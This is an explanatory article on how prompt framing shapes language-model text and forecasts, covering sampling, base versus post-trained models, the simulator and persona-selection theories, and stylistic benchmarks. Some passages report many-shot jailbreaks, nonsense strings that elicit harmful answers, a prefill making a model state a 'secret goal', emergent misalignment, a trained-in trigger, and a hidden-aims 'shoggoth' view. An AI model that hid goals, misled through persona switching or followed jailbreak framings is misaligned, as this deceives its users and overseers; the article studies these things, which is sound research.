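# How prompt framing shapes the text and predictions of large language models

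## What a prompt does to a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. People steer it with a prompt, the text it receives before it starts writing. Part of any prompt is the task, such as a question to answer, a passage to translate or an event to forecast. The rest is prompt framing, which includes the kind of document the prompt resembles, its tone, the role it assigns, and any information about the date, source or situation. Framing can change both the wording of a model's answers and the probabilities it gives. Whether such a change is a fault depends on what the model is used for.

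### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In one example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the model draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and computes new probabilities from the longer text. If it adds "all", the next token is "the" with probability 0.77. The model repeats this process until it produces a special token that ends the response.

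This weighted draw is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The network gives each token a raw score u, and the token's probability is exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u/τ) over all tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with the four words above, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5, and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, which is close to always choosing the top word. At τ = 10, the four words are nearly equal, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Comparing two framings therefore requires many runs, or the probabilities themselves, because a single pair of answers may differ by chance.

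So one answer is a draw from a distribution over possible answers, and that distribution is conditional on the prompt. Conditioning means narrowing a probability distribution by fixing some of what is known. For an answer made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ:

P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The whole prompt appears in every factor of the formula, so a heading, a greeting or a spelling mistake enters the calculation in the same way as the question. The prompt can also include text the user never sees. Most chat products place a system prompt before the user's words to set the model's role and tone, and the one for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. Small effects can grow because each token the model writes becomes context for the next. If a framing changes the first word from "Yes" to "Well", the model then writes the rest of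 the answer to follow "Well".

### Base models and post-trained models

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, which produces a base model. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as though the sentence came from a list of office-holders. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, wrote a complete sentence naming Bush and added the dates of his two terms. Both named the right president, but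 the base model continued the text, while the post-trained model treated it as a question to answer.

A model can also continue a prompt without doing what it asks. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two early failures of OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, the model wrote an English sentence in which the small dog crossed the road. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote a similar request about gravity. Either output could plausibly be the next line of a web page. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives a similar example, with outputs from the base and post-trained versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, in response to a worker's plea for advice. It attributes the base model's trouble to missing context: "nobody told it this was a conversation."

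A base model's wrong answer is hard to interpret. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose, followed by an explanation of the mistake. A base model that continues "Question: … Answer:" with a wrong option may be about to produce such an explanation, and a researcher who records only the first letter would miss it. They also gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 more in which the second premise was "Sam made dinner". The conclusion "Sam made dinner" follows in the first form, but "Ann had lunch" does not follow in the second. Most of the models completed most prompts of both forms with the clause that the second premise had not repeated. This is consistent with matching a verbal pattern, though a model that attempted the logic and failed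 would produce much the same results. The experiment included no post-trained models, so it provides no evidence that further training corrects the error.

Post-training changes which continuations are probable. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In preference training, they raise the probability of responses that people or other models chose over alternatives. For mathematics and similar tasks, they use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones. Special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's. Chan and colleagues argue that the text after the assistant's marker in this training data is always meant to be a successful response, so a likely continuation is also meant to be a good answer.

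The boundary between base and post-trained models is not sharp. Developers now often mix instruction data into the first stage of training, and Lambert notes that newer base models are more flexible as a result. Prompting alone can also make a base model respond as an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's request, and the base model continued the pattern. According to the paper, post-training refines a character the base model could already produce. This is one version of the theory that models continue a framing as a simulator or actor would. Whether or not that theory is right, a post-trained model still computes each token from the entire prompt.

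### Genre, register and stated context

Framing includes genre, register and stated context. Genre is the kind of document a text belongs to, such as a news report, a play script or an exam question. Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, which linguists measure by counting features such as pronouns, tenses and sentence structures. Stated context consists of the prompt's claims about the situation, such as what the date is, who is speaking and whether the scenario is a test.

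The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, treat genre and register as two ways of looking at the same text. Genre covers the conventions that shape a whole text, some of which occur only once, like the opening and closing of a letter. Register covers features that recur throughout and serve a purpose. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are addressing each other, whereas a news reporter has no particular reader to address and rarely has reason to mention personal feelings. A few paragraphs are enough to study register, but studying genre may require the complete document.

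One short question can appear in all sorts of company. The continuations below are what a reader would expect, and no model produced them.

| Presentation | Prompt | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Exam item | Section B, question 7. What is the capital of Australia? [1 mark] Correct answer: | Canberra |
| Forum post | ok dumb question but what is the capital of australia?? i have a bet on this | "Canberra, pay up", or a joke, or an argument about Sydney |
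| Line in a play | QUIZMASTER (leaning in): What is the capital of Australia? DEREK (who has never opened an atlas): | "Sydney!" |

The question about Australia's capital is the same in each prompt. The exam item is impersonal and implies that a correct answer will follow. The forum post has lower-case letters, a first-person pronoun and a bet. In the play, "Sydney" is a good prediction of what comes next, mainly because of the stage direction about Derek, even though it is the wrong answer. A model that writes "Sydney" there may still be able to give the correct capital in response to another prompt.

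### Two meanings of "framing"

Writers on public opinion and psychology also use the word "framing", in more than one sense. In a survey of definitions, Druckman (2001) found that some scholars use it for the "words, images, phrases" and manner of presentation in a message. Prompt framing has this broad sense and covers any way of presenting a task, including ways that add facts or change what a sensible answer would be.

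Psychologists often use "framing" in a narrower sense. The encyclopedia entry *Equivalence and emphasis frames* reserves the term equivalence frame for logically equivalent presentations of the same matter, an idea it traces to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, so 400 will die; the other is a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Most people choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths. The outcomes are the same under both wordings, so a consistent person should choose the same programme both times. An emphasis frame stresses one side of an issue over another, as when one speaker presents a tax as money for schools and another presents it as a burden on shops. Those descriptions are not equivalent,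 so a listener may have good reason to respond to them differently.

A framing effect in the narrow sense therefore implies inconsistency. In the broad sense, it is only a difference in output, which may or may not be a mistake. If swapping "saved" for "die" changes a model's answer, the change is a mistake because both wordings describe the same outcomes. A difference in output between an exam item and a play is not enough to show a mistake, since the two prompts are for different kinds of text.

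### Forecasts and how to score them

A researcher can get the probability of an event from a language model in several ways. A direct prompt asks for a prediction, and the model writes "70%" as it would write any other text. The researcher can instead read off the probability of "yes" as the next token, or run the prompt many times and count how often each outcome appears. These methods can give different numbers. The next-token probability describes how likely a document is to continue with "yes", which matches the chance of the event only to the extent that training has made the two agree.

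Forecasting tests also depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its developer says the training data contains little or nothing. If an event happened before the cutoff, a model that forecasts it correctly may be recalling the outcome from its training data. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 questions collected between July and December 2024 from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and chose models whose stated cutoffs fell between September 2023 and the start of July 2024. The cutoff also makes it important to state the current date in the prompt, because without that date or a tool to look it up, a model can only guess how much time has passed since its training data ended.

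The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 on Lu's main question set with a direct prompt, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.274, which is worse than always answering 50%. Scores from different question sets are only loosely comparable, because some sets are harder.

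The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If an event has a true probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. The score also penalizes unwarranted confidence heavily. Suppose a change of framing moves a model's forecast from 70% to 90%. If the event happens, the score improves by 0.08, from 0.09 to 0.01. If it does not, the score worsens by 0.32, from 0.49 to 0.81. The change improves the expected score only if the true probability is above 80%.

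Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. A forecaster can be calibrated without being very accurate. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. One who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and has both rates right, is also calibrated but scores 0.09 because they are better at telling wet days from dry ones.

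### Framing that carries information

A framing should change a model's forecast if it carries information about the outcome. A framing F carries information about an outcome Y, given a question Q, when a well-informed person would assign different values to P(Y | Q, F) and P(Y | Q). For example, a model forecasting whether a bill will have passed by June should use a true statement of today's date but ignore the name of the newsreader in a fictional broadcast.

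How much a prompt's genre matters depends on what is being predicted. Genre nearly always helps predict the next line of a document, and a base model that ignored it would predict badly. But whether a question about next month's inflation rate appears in an exam or a play gives a forecaster almost no information about the rate. Sensitivity to genre can therefore help a model predict text but be a defect when someone uses the same model to forecast.

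Many cases fall between these. A forum post asking whether a minister has "really" resigned is some evidence of a rumour. Even logically equivalent wordings can convey different information, because people choose their words for reasons. For example, someone who calls a glass half empty has probably seen it fuller. A prompt may also state a false date, which a model often cannot check. Experimenters therefore hold the relevant facts fixed, vary only the presentation, and record whether the forecast changes. A change does not by itself show that accuracy suffered, because a forecast can move closer to the truth even when the new wording adds no information. Testing whether this happens more often than chance requires scoring the forecasts against actual outcomes.

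## The theory that models continue a framing, as simulators or actors

One explanation for framing effects is that a language model treats a prompt as the start of a document and continues it as the document's likely author would. An exam paper and a play suggest different authors, so the same question can get a different answer in each. Writers have compared the model to a simulator, an actor, a novelist and an improviser. They disagree about whether anything with aims of its own produces the characters in the model's text, but their comparisons rest on the same piece of probability theory.

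### How the idea developed

The idea grew out of practical work on prompts. OpenAI's researchers had found that GPT-3, a 2020 model, did better at many tasks when the prompt contained solved examples, and many people concluded that it learned the task from those examples. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that the examples mainly locate a task the model has already learned. They tested this on French-to-English translation, because ten sentences are too few to learn a language from. The scores below use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

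| Prompt | Smaller model (about 6.7 billion parameters) | Larger model (about 13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| The labels "French:" and "English:", no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The same labels, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| A sentence about a "masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the larger model, a prompt with only two labels produced better translations than one with ten examples. Adding one example to the labels made the translations worse, and the outputs suggested that the model had taken the example for an earlier part of the same story. A prompt describing a masterful translator scored three points higher than the labels on the smaller model and 0.4 points lower on the larger. This was a single task, and OpenAI had reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples,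 so examples can still help. But much of what looked like learning from examples came from making clear what kind of text should follow.

Reynolds and McDonell compared GPT-3 to a crowd of authors. Its probabilities cover all the ways anyone might continue the text, so an ambiguous prompt gets continuations that seem to come from different people. They advised writing prompts that allow the right continuation and rule out the wrong ones. For example, a user who asks the model to explain things simply and point out mistakes may get a comic dialogue with an increasingly exasperated tutor. A scene between a teacher and a student is safer, because those roles already imply patience.

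In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus named the theory in the essay "Simulators", which separates a rule from the things that obey it. The laws of physics govern a student taking an exam, but a failing grade reflects the student's knowledge rather than a limit of those laws. Janus proposed that a language model is likewise a rule for continuing text, the simulator, and that the characters and events in the text are simulacra. A simulacrum can have goals or false beliefs that the model does not share. On this view, a poor answer reflects the character that one prompt produced, and another prompt may produce a better answer. The model's original training rewards matching what people write, including their mistakes, so the theory does not treat the model as an oracle that tries to give true answers.

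Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, turned the idea into testable claims. He proposed that a model predicting the next word sometimes forms a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that this representation affects what the model writes. As a demonstration, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author.

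Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. The network did not express consistent beliefs from one article to the next, but it could generate text that fitted an author with consistent beliefs.

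Authors do not recite fixed lists of facts, and models keep track of a story's facts less reliably than authors do. A version of GPT-3 wrote that a narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then wrote that the mother had always made it for them in childhood. The same version did better with a scene in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, Pat predicted that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, but the narration added that this was incorrect, so the model could produce the right answer in both cases.

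Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots. They preferred to compare a chatbot to an improviser, and found the comparison to an actor who has studied one part misleading. Many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. In their example, the chatbot plays 20 questions and has to choose the object. It need not settle on one at the start, because it can make up each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

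The role-play account also explains some confident errors. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it has no way to learn the date. In this account, if it names France as the champions, it is playing a knowledgeable person who lives before the final. Shanahan and colleagues took no position on whether the network contains anything that corresponds to separate characters. They discussed only base models, so it is unclear how well the account describes models trained further with rewards.

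### The mixture formula

These versions of the idea share a formula. Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation, and z a hidden source, such as an author, a character or a kind of document. Then:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The first factor, P(z | x), is the probability that the text comes from source z, given the prompt. The second is the probability that this source would continue with y. The probability of y is thus an average over sources, with more weight on sources that fit the prompt better. By Bayes' rule, P(z | x) is proportional to P(z) × P(x | z), or how common the source is times how likely it is to produce the prompt.

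In Andreas's encyclopedia, z is the type of author. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona under this definition, so predicting their text requires both the persona and the situation, which is why x appears in both factors. *R²A* (2026) gives a version of the formula with an integral over personas and calls the two factors selection and realization. A model may select the wrong expert for a task, or select the right one and imitate it badly. The formula describes only behaviour, and the network need not have separate parts for selection and realization.

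Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma used the same reasoning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) to explain why solved examples help, giving a mathematical form to the claim that examples locate a task. In their account, each training document has a hidden concept, which a model has to infer to predict the document well. A prompt made of solved examples is an odd document because the examples do not follow on from one another, but they share a concept, and each extra example makes that concept more probable. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. They found the same behaviour in small networks trained on artificial text.

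A small example shows how much a framing can change a model's predictions. Suppose a model has learned from a reference work and a folklore forum, and is given a prompt about the myth that going out with wet hair causes colds. The prompt opens with "My grandmother always said".

| | Reference work | Folklore forum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents, P(z) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the opening, P(x given z) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
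| Product of the two | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| Probability of the source after the opening, P(z given x) | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Probability of repeating the myth | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Before the opening, the chance of the myth is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.60, or about 0.22. After it, the chance is 0.19 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.60, or about 0.50. The opening more than doubles the probability of the myth without changing anything the model learned about colds. The 0.50 figure is correct as a prediction of text but worthless as an estimate of whether wet hair causes colds.

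If the model then writes the myth, the probability that the source is the forum rises from 0.81 to 0.98, and the next sentences will sound even more like a forum post. If it writes something else, that probability falls to 0.64.

Extra cues have less and less effect. The opening is ten times as common in the forum as in the reference work, so it multiplies the odds of the forum by ten. A second, independent cue of the same strength would multiply them by ten again, but the chance of the myth would rise only from 0.50 to 0.59, and it can never pass 0.60, the rate in the forum. The example assumes that the opening affects only the choice of source. In practice, a reference work that quotes a grandmother may be about to correct her, in which case 0.05 would be too high.

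### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extended this reasoning to post-training. Their persona selection model starts from the claim that a base model has learned a distribution over personas. It includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, the character who speaks in the assistant's turns and might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training examples then act as evidence, shifting weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the desired response. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it further. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what an AI product will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

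Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the persona may not explain everything a model does, and that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for using software tools. They also say that the Assistant may differ between contexts, and that the model can break character or play the character badly. They do not claim that the underlying ideas are new.

As part of their evidence, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's training would reward this goal. The prompt had already given the speaker a secret goal, and the model supplied the sort that an AI in a story would have, so the reply doesn't show that Claude has this goal.

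Removing the usual framing also has a large effect. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, the model closed the quotation mark and continued with the settings of a programming notebook instead of writing a poem, as though the request had been a line in a data file. Many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, also fit the theory, because the examples are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant in that prompt complies with everything.

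If post-training mostly selects from what is already in the base model, base models should contain much of the Assistant's psychology. Consistent with this, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers could detect emotional content from the internal activity of both base and post-trained models. The available personas also change over time. *llms roleplay characters*, a defence of the theory, points out that the first chatbots had no training text about the character they were supposed to play. Newer models were trained on a lot of text about how chatbots behave, so older chatbots are now among the sources of their personas.

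### An engine or an actor with its own aims

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own, so any goal the Assistant pursues belongs to the character. At the other end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature behind a friendly mask, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. On this view, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. An actor playing Hamlet could similarly slip in a plea for higher pay, though the shoggoth's aims need not be human ones.

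An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona the model uses. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, its answer is misleading even though neither character is lying, and studying Alice's honesty would not reveal the problem.

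Plots can also shape a model's behaviour. A model may be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupt, even though the assistant has no such intention at the start. Plots also complicate forecasts drawn from fiction. A thriller needs a crisis, so a crisis in a generated thriller may reflect what the plot requires more than the state of the world.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant persona to explain most of what a model does. Post-training may mainly draw out existing abilities, and reusing a learned persona is an easy way to satisfy training that rewards helpful conversation. The evidence for the first is mixed. They cite work in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, and other work in which small models seemed to acquire real skill at chess puzzles during later training. Programs have also learned chess and Go through rewards alone,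 with no human character to imitate. More reward training could therefore make models more likely to develop aims that belong to no persona.

The engine and shoggoth views lead to the same predictions for most questions about framing, because in both views the model plays whatever part the prompt suggests. Their predictions differ when the model has a stake in the answer.

### Does a model trained with rewards still predict text?

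Reward training does not aim at predicting text, but in one common form the result stays close to conditioning. The developer maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a number β that sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution is:

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here r is the reward, and ∝ means "proportional to". The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the exponential term as the evidence, but the developer decides how strong that evidence is. Suppose the old model gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, and only B earns a reward, of 1. With β = 1, the probability of B rises to 23%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.96%, which is a poor guide to how often a person would write B. Training also stops short of the ideal solution, so even this weaker link to the original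 text is approximate.

Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user's request depends on a coin flip: a probability problem about dice if it lands heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off at "it came up", so the next word is still the user's and the Assistant should not be speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, it favoured whichever side led to the task that the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

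Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Nguyen used 100 pairs of tasks and varied their order and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that any bias toward the word "heads" would cancel out. The score is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so a fair coin scores 0. Base models scored near 0. Among six post-trained models that Nguyen studied further, scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 14B, which gave the harmless outcome a probability of 83%. Larger models usually showed more bias, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.58, less than the 14B model, and Gemma 3 4B slightly favored the harmful outcome.

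The developers of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B released a copy from each stage of training, which helps show when the change happened. Nguyen found almost no bias after instruction tuning and a sharp jump after preference training on chat responses. A related model that went through the same stages, but with preference data that ranked reasoning rather than conduct, never developed the bias. The preferences in the data therefore seem to matter more than the training method.

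Nguyen also asked six models directly which task they would prefer. All six chose the harmless task every time, but by different margins, and pairs with a wider margin tended to produce a larger bias in the coin flip (a correlation of 0.46 across 600 results). The simpler explanation that post-training taught the models what users are like fits the bias poorly. Safety training contains many harmful requests, so a model that learned about users from it should expect more of them, but the bias is toward harmless ones.

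Nguyen's results rule out the strict engine view, in which a post-trained model is still a neutral predictor that has an Assistant among its characters. They leave two explanations open: the Assistant's traits may have carried over into the way the model portrays other speakers, or training may have put preferences into the predictor itself. A stated probability could therefore lean towards outcomes the Assistant would like, as well as towards what a likely author would write. The test used artificial messages with extreme tasks, so it does not show how large this lean would be on a question about inflation or an election.

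Critics expect the persona to matter less as reward training grows. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues predicted that heavy training would distort the Assistant until the character could no longer be distinguished from the model. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises the longer-term objection that a human-like persona would not develop into a superintelligence the way a human would, so its values could turn out differently. In response to the general worry, Marks and colleagues say that reward training grew substantially in 2025 without making their theory a worse guide. This is their impression, and it covers only one year.

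### Can the theory fail?

The mixture formula alone cannot be proved wrong, because anyone can write any set of probabilities as an average over hidden sources if they can invent a new source for every prompt. The theory can be tested only if it limits the sources to kinds of author that appear in the training text, keeps them the same from prompt to prompt, and requires their weights to follow Bayes' rule.

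Training a model to write insecure code can make it hostile in unrelated conversations, a result known as emergent misalignment. In their post, Marks and colleagues count this as support for the theory because malicious people write insecure code. A commenter objected that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean well, so the theory would also have explained the model staying friendly. One of them replied that the training examples were too blatant to look like carelessness, and that the right test is whether hostility increases from its level before training.

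According to the formula, whether hostility rises depends on how much more likely malicious authors are than others to write such code. How hostile the model ends up also depends on how common malicious authors were to begin with. So the theory does predict a direction, as the author says, but the commenter is right that it does not predict a size unless someone measures both quantities. The commenter conceded that one result was harder to explain away, in which a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century. The commenter added that predictions made in advance would be worth more than explanations made afterwards.

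Explaining errors as bad acting also makes the theory harder to refute. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which few people with their mathematical ability would do. Marks and colleagues compare this to a character in a novel getting the boiling point of water wrong because the novelist doesn't know it. They similarly treat nonsense strings that make models give harmful answers as bugs that disrupt the performance. Both explanations are plausible. But if human-like behaviour counts as the persona and everything else counts as a poor performance, no behaviour can count against the theory. Another commenter questioned how human-like models are, since they write whole files of code in one pass without tiring and start each session with no memory of the last.

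Some newer experiments could have contradicted the theory. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained a model only on third-person stories about human characters, with no examples of how an assistant should behave. In some of them, helpful and friendly characters talked about crows in response to a trigger. After training, assistants took on traits from the characters who resembled them. The stories should not have had this effect if the Assistant were a separate mechanism that post-training had built from nothing.

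### Predictions that evidence can check

The theory is useful for studying framing to the extent that it forbids some results. Its main predictions are these:

- Text written to a genre prompt should resemble human writing in that genre on features that linguists can count. Base models should come closer than post-trained ones, because post-training puts extra weight on a single persona.
- Cues about the source should add up, with diminishing effect, and conflicting cues should partly cancel. Rewording that gives no clue about the source should change little. If a stray space moves answers as much as a change of genre does, something other than inference about authors is at work.
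- Calling a scenario a test should change behaviour in the direction that characters in such documents would change theirs.
- An expert role should readily change a model's style. It should improve accuracy only where the model already has knowledge that its usual persona does not use.
- A model told to answer from an earlier date should make the mistakes of a well-informed person of that time. Knowledge of later events in its answers would mean that it had selected the right character and played it badly.
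- A document dated in the future cannot give a model facts that its training data lacks. It may draw out a better guess than a direct question does, or a guess that makes a better story.
- Training on one narrow behaviour should strengthen other traits that go with it in human writing. Researchers should also be able to find a representation of the source inside the network before the answer appears, and changing it should change the answer.

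## Genre and register in generated text, measured against human writing

If a model continues the framing it is given, it should match the style of the text in its prompt. Linguists test this by giving a model only the start of a human text, then counting grammatical features in the model's continuation and in the human one. In English, the best base models are, on average, close to the human originals in style. Post-trained models tend towards dense, formal prose, and their style varies less between genres.

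### Biber's multidimensional analysis

Most of these comparisons use a method that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. A program measures 67 features of each text, such as its average word length and how often it uses past-tense verbs, second-person pronouns and passives. A statistical technique called factor analysis then finds groups of features that tend to occur together. For example, texts with many past-tense verbs also tend to have many third-person pronouns, because stories are mostly about what other people did. Biber found six such groups, which he called dimensions, in texts from 23 registers and named each one after the function its features share. He named the group with past-tense verbs "narrative versus non-narrative discourse".

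A text's score on a dimension combines the rates of that dimension's features, and features typical of the opposite end lower the score. "I think you're right" would score as involved rather than informational because it has a verb of thinking, the present tense, and first- and second-person pronouns. "Implementation of the revised regulations requires parliamentary approval" would score as informational because it has long words and many nouns.

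Six scores are easier to interpret than 67 counts, but they can hide errors that cancel out. For example, past-tense verbs and participial clauses (such as "Smiling" in "Smiling, she left") both raise the narrative score. A model that writes too few of one and too many of the other could therefore get the same narrative score as human writing.

### The English and Czech benchmark

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied the method to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The oldest was davinci-002, a base model, and the newest was GPT-4.5, from February 2025. The human texts came from two multi-genre collections. BE21, which covers contemporary British English, supplied 500 samples of about 2,000 words each. Koditex, which covers Czech, supplied 676 samples after the researchers left out speech, poetry,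 translations and all but one excerpt from each work.

Each model received the first 500 words of a human text and wrote a continuation, which the researchers compared with the rest of that text. The continuations form two public corpora, AI Brown in English and AI Koditex in Czech, with about 48 million tokens in total. A companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), reports that base models received only the excerpt. Post-trained models tended to summarize the excerpt or answer questions in it, so the researchers also told them to continue "in the same manner and style" for at least 5,000 words. The researchers deleted refusals and openings such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation", but kept cases where a model wrote a tamer story instead of the requested text.

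Human writers don't hold their style perfectly steady either. In the English samples, the later part was on average 1.5 points more informational than the first 500 words. The benchmark therefore scales a model's error on each dimension by the drift in human texts:

b = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part)

The overall score is B = √(b₁² + b₂² + …), with one term for each dimension, and lower is better. A standard error measures uncertainty about an average, so it shrinks as the number of texts grows. With 500 texts, it is about 1/22 of the spread in drift between texts, so a score of 22 on one dimension means an average shift about as large as that spread. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. A model that made half its texts too chatty and the other half too formal could score zero, because the score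 measures consistent shifts in one direction and captures little of the variation between texts.

### Styles that models match and miss

Most models leaned the same way in English, though by very different amounts.

| Dimension | Its two ends | Most models, compared with the human text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved / informational | More informational |
| 2 | Narrative / non-narrative | Close |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation ("here", "yesterday") / explicit reference | More explicit, often by a lot |
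| 4 | Openly persuasive / neutral | No general pattern reported |
| 5 | Abstract / non-abstract | Less abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in speech / planned | Close |

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same design and reported results for individual features. They split human texts from six genres into chunks of about 500 words, gave the first chunk of each to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Llama 3, and compared the continuations with the second chunk of the human text. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained. GPT-4o wrote participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations, which are nouns like "development" made from verbs or adjectives, at 2.1 times the human rate. It used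 agentless passives, which leave out who did the action, about half as often as people did.

These counts fit the shifts in the table. In Biber's scheme, nominalizations mark explicit reference and passives mark abstract style.

Some differences in vocabulary are even larger. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as human writers did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. The phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in AI Brown and never in BE21. Base models rarely produce the phrase, but post-trained models from several companies do. Milička and colleagues suggest that it spreads when developers train new models on text from older ones.

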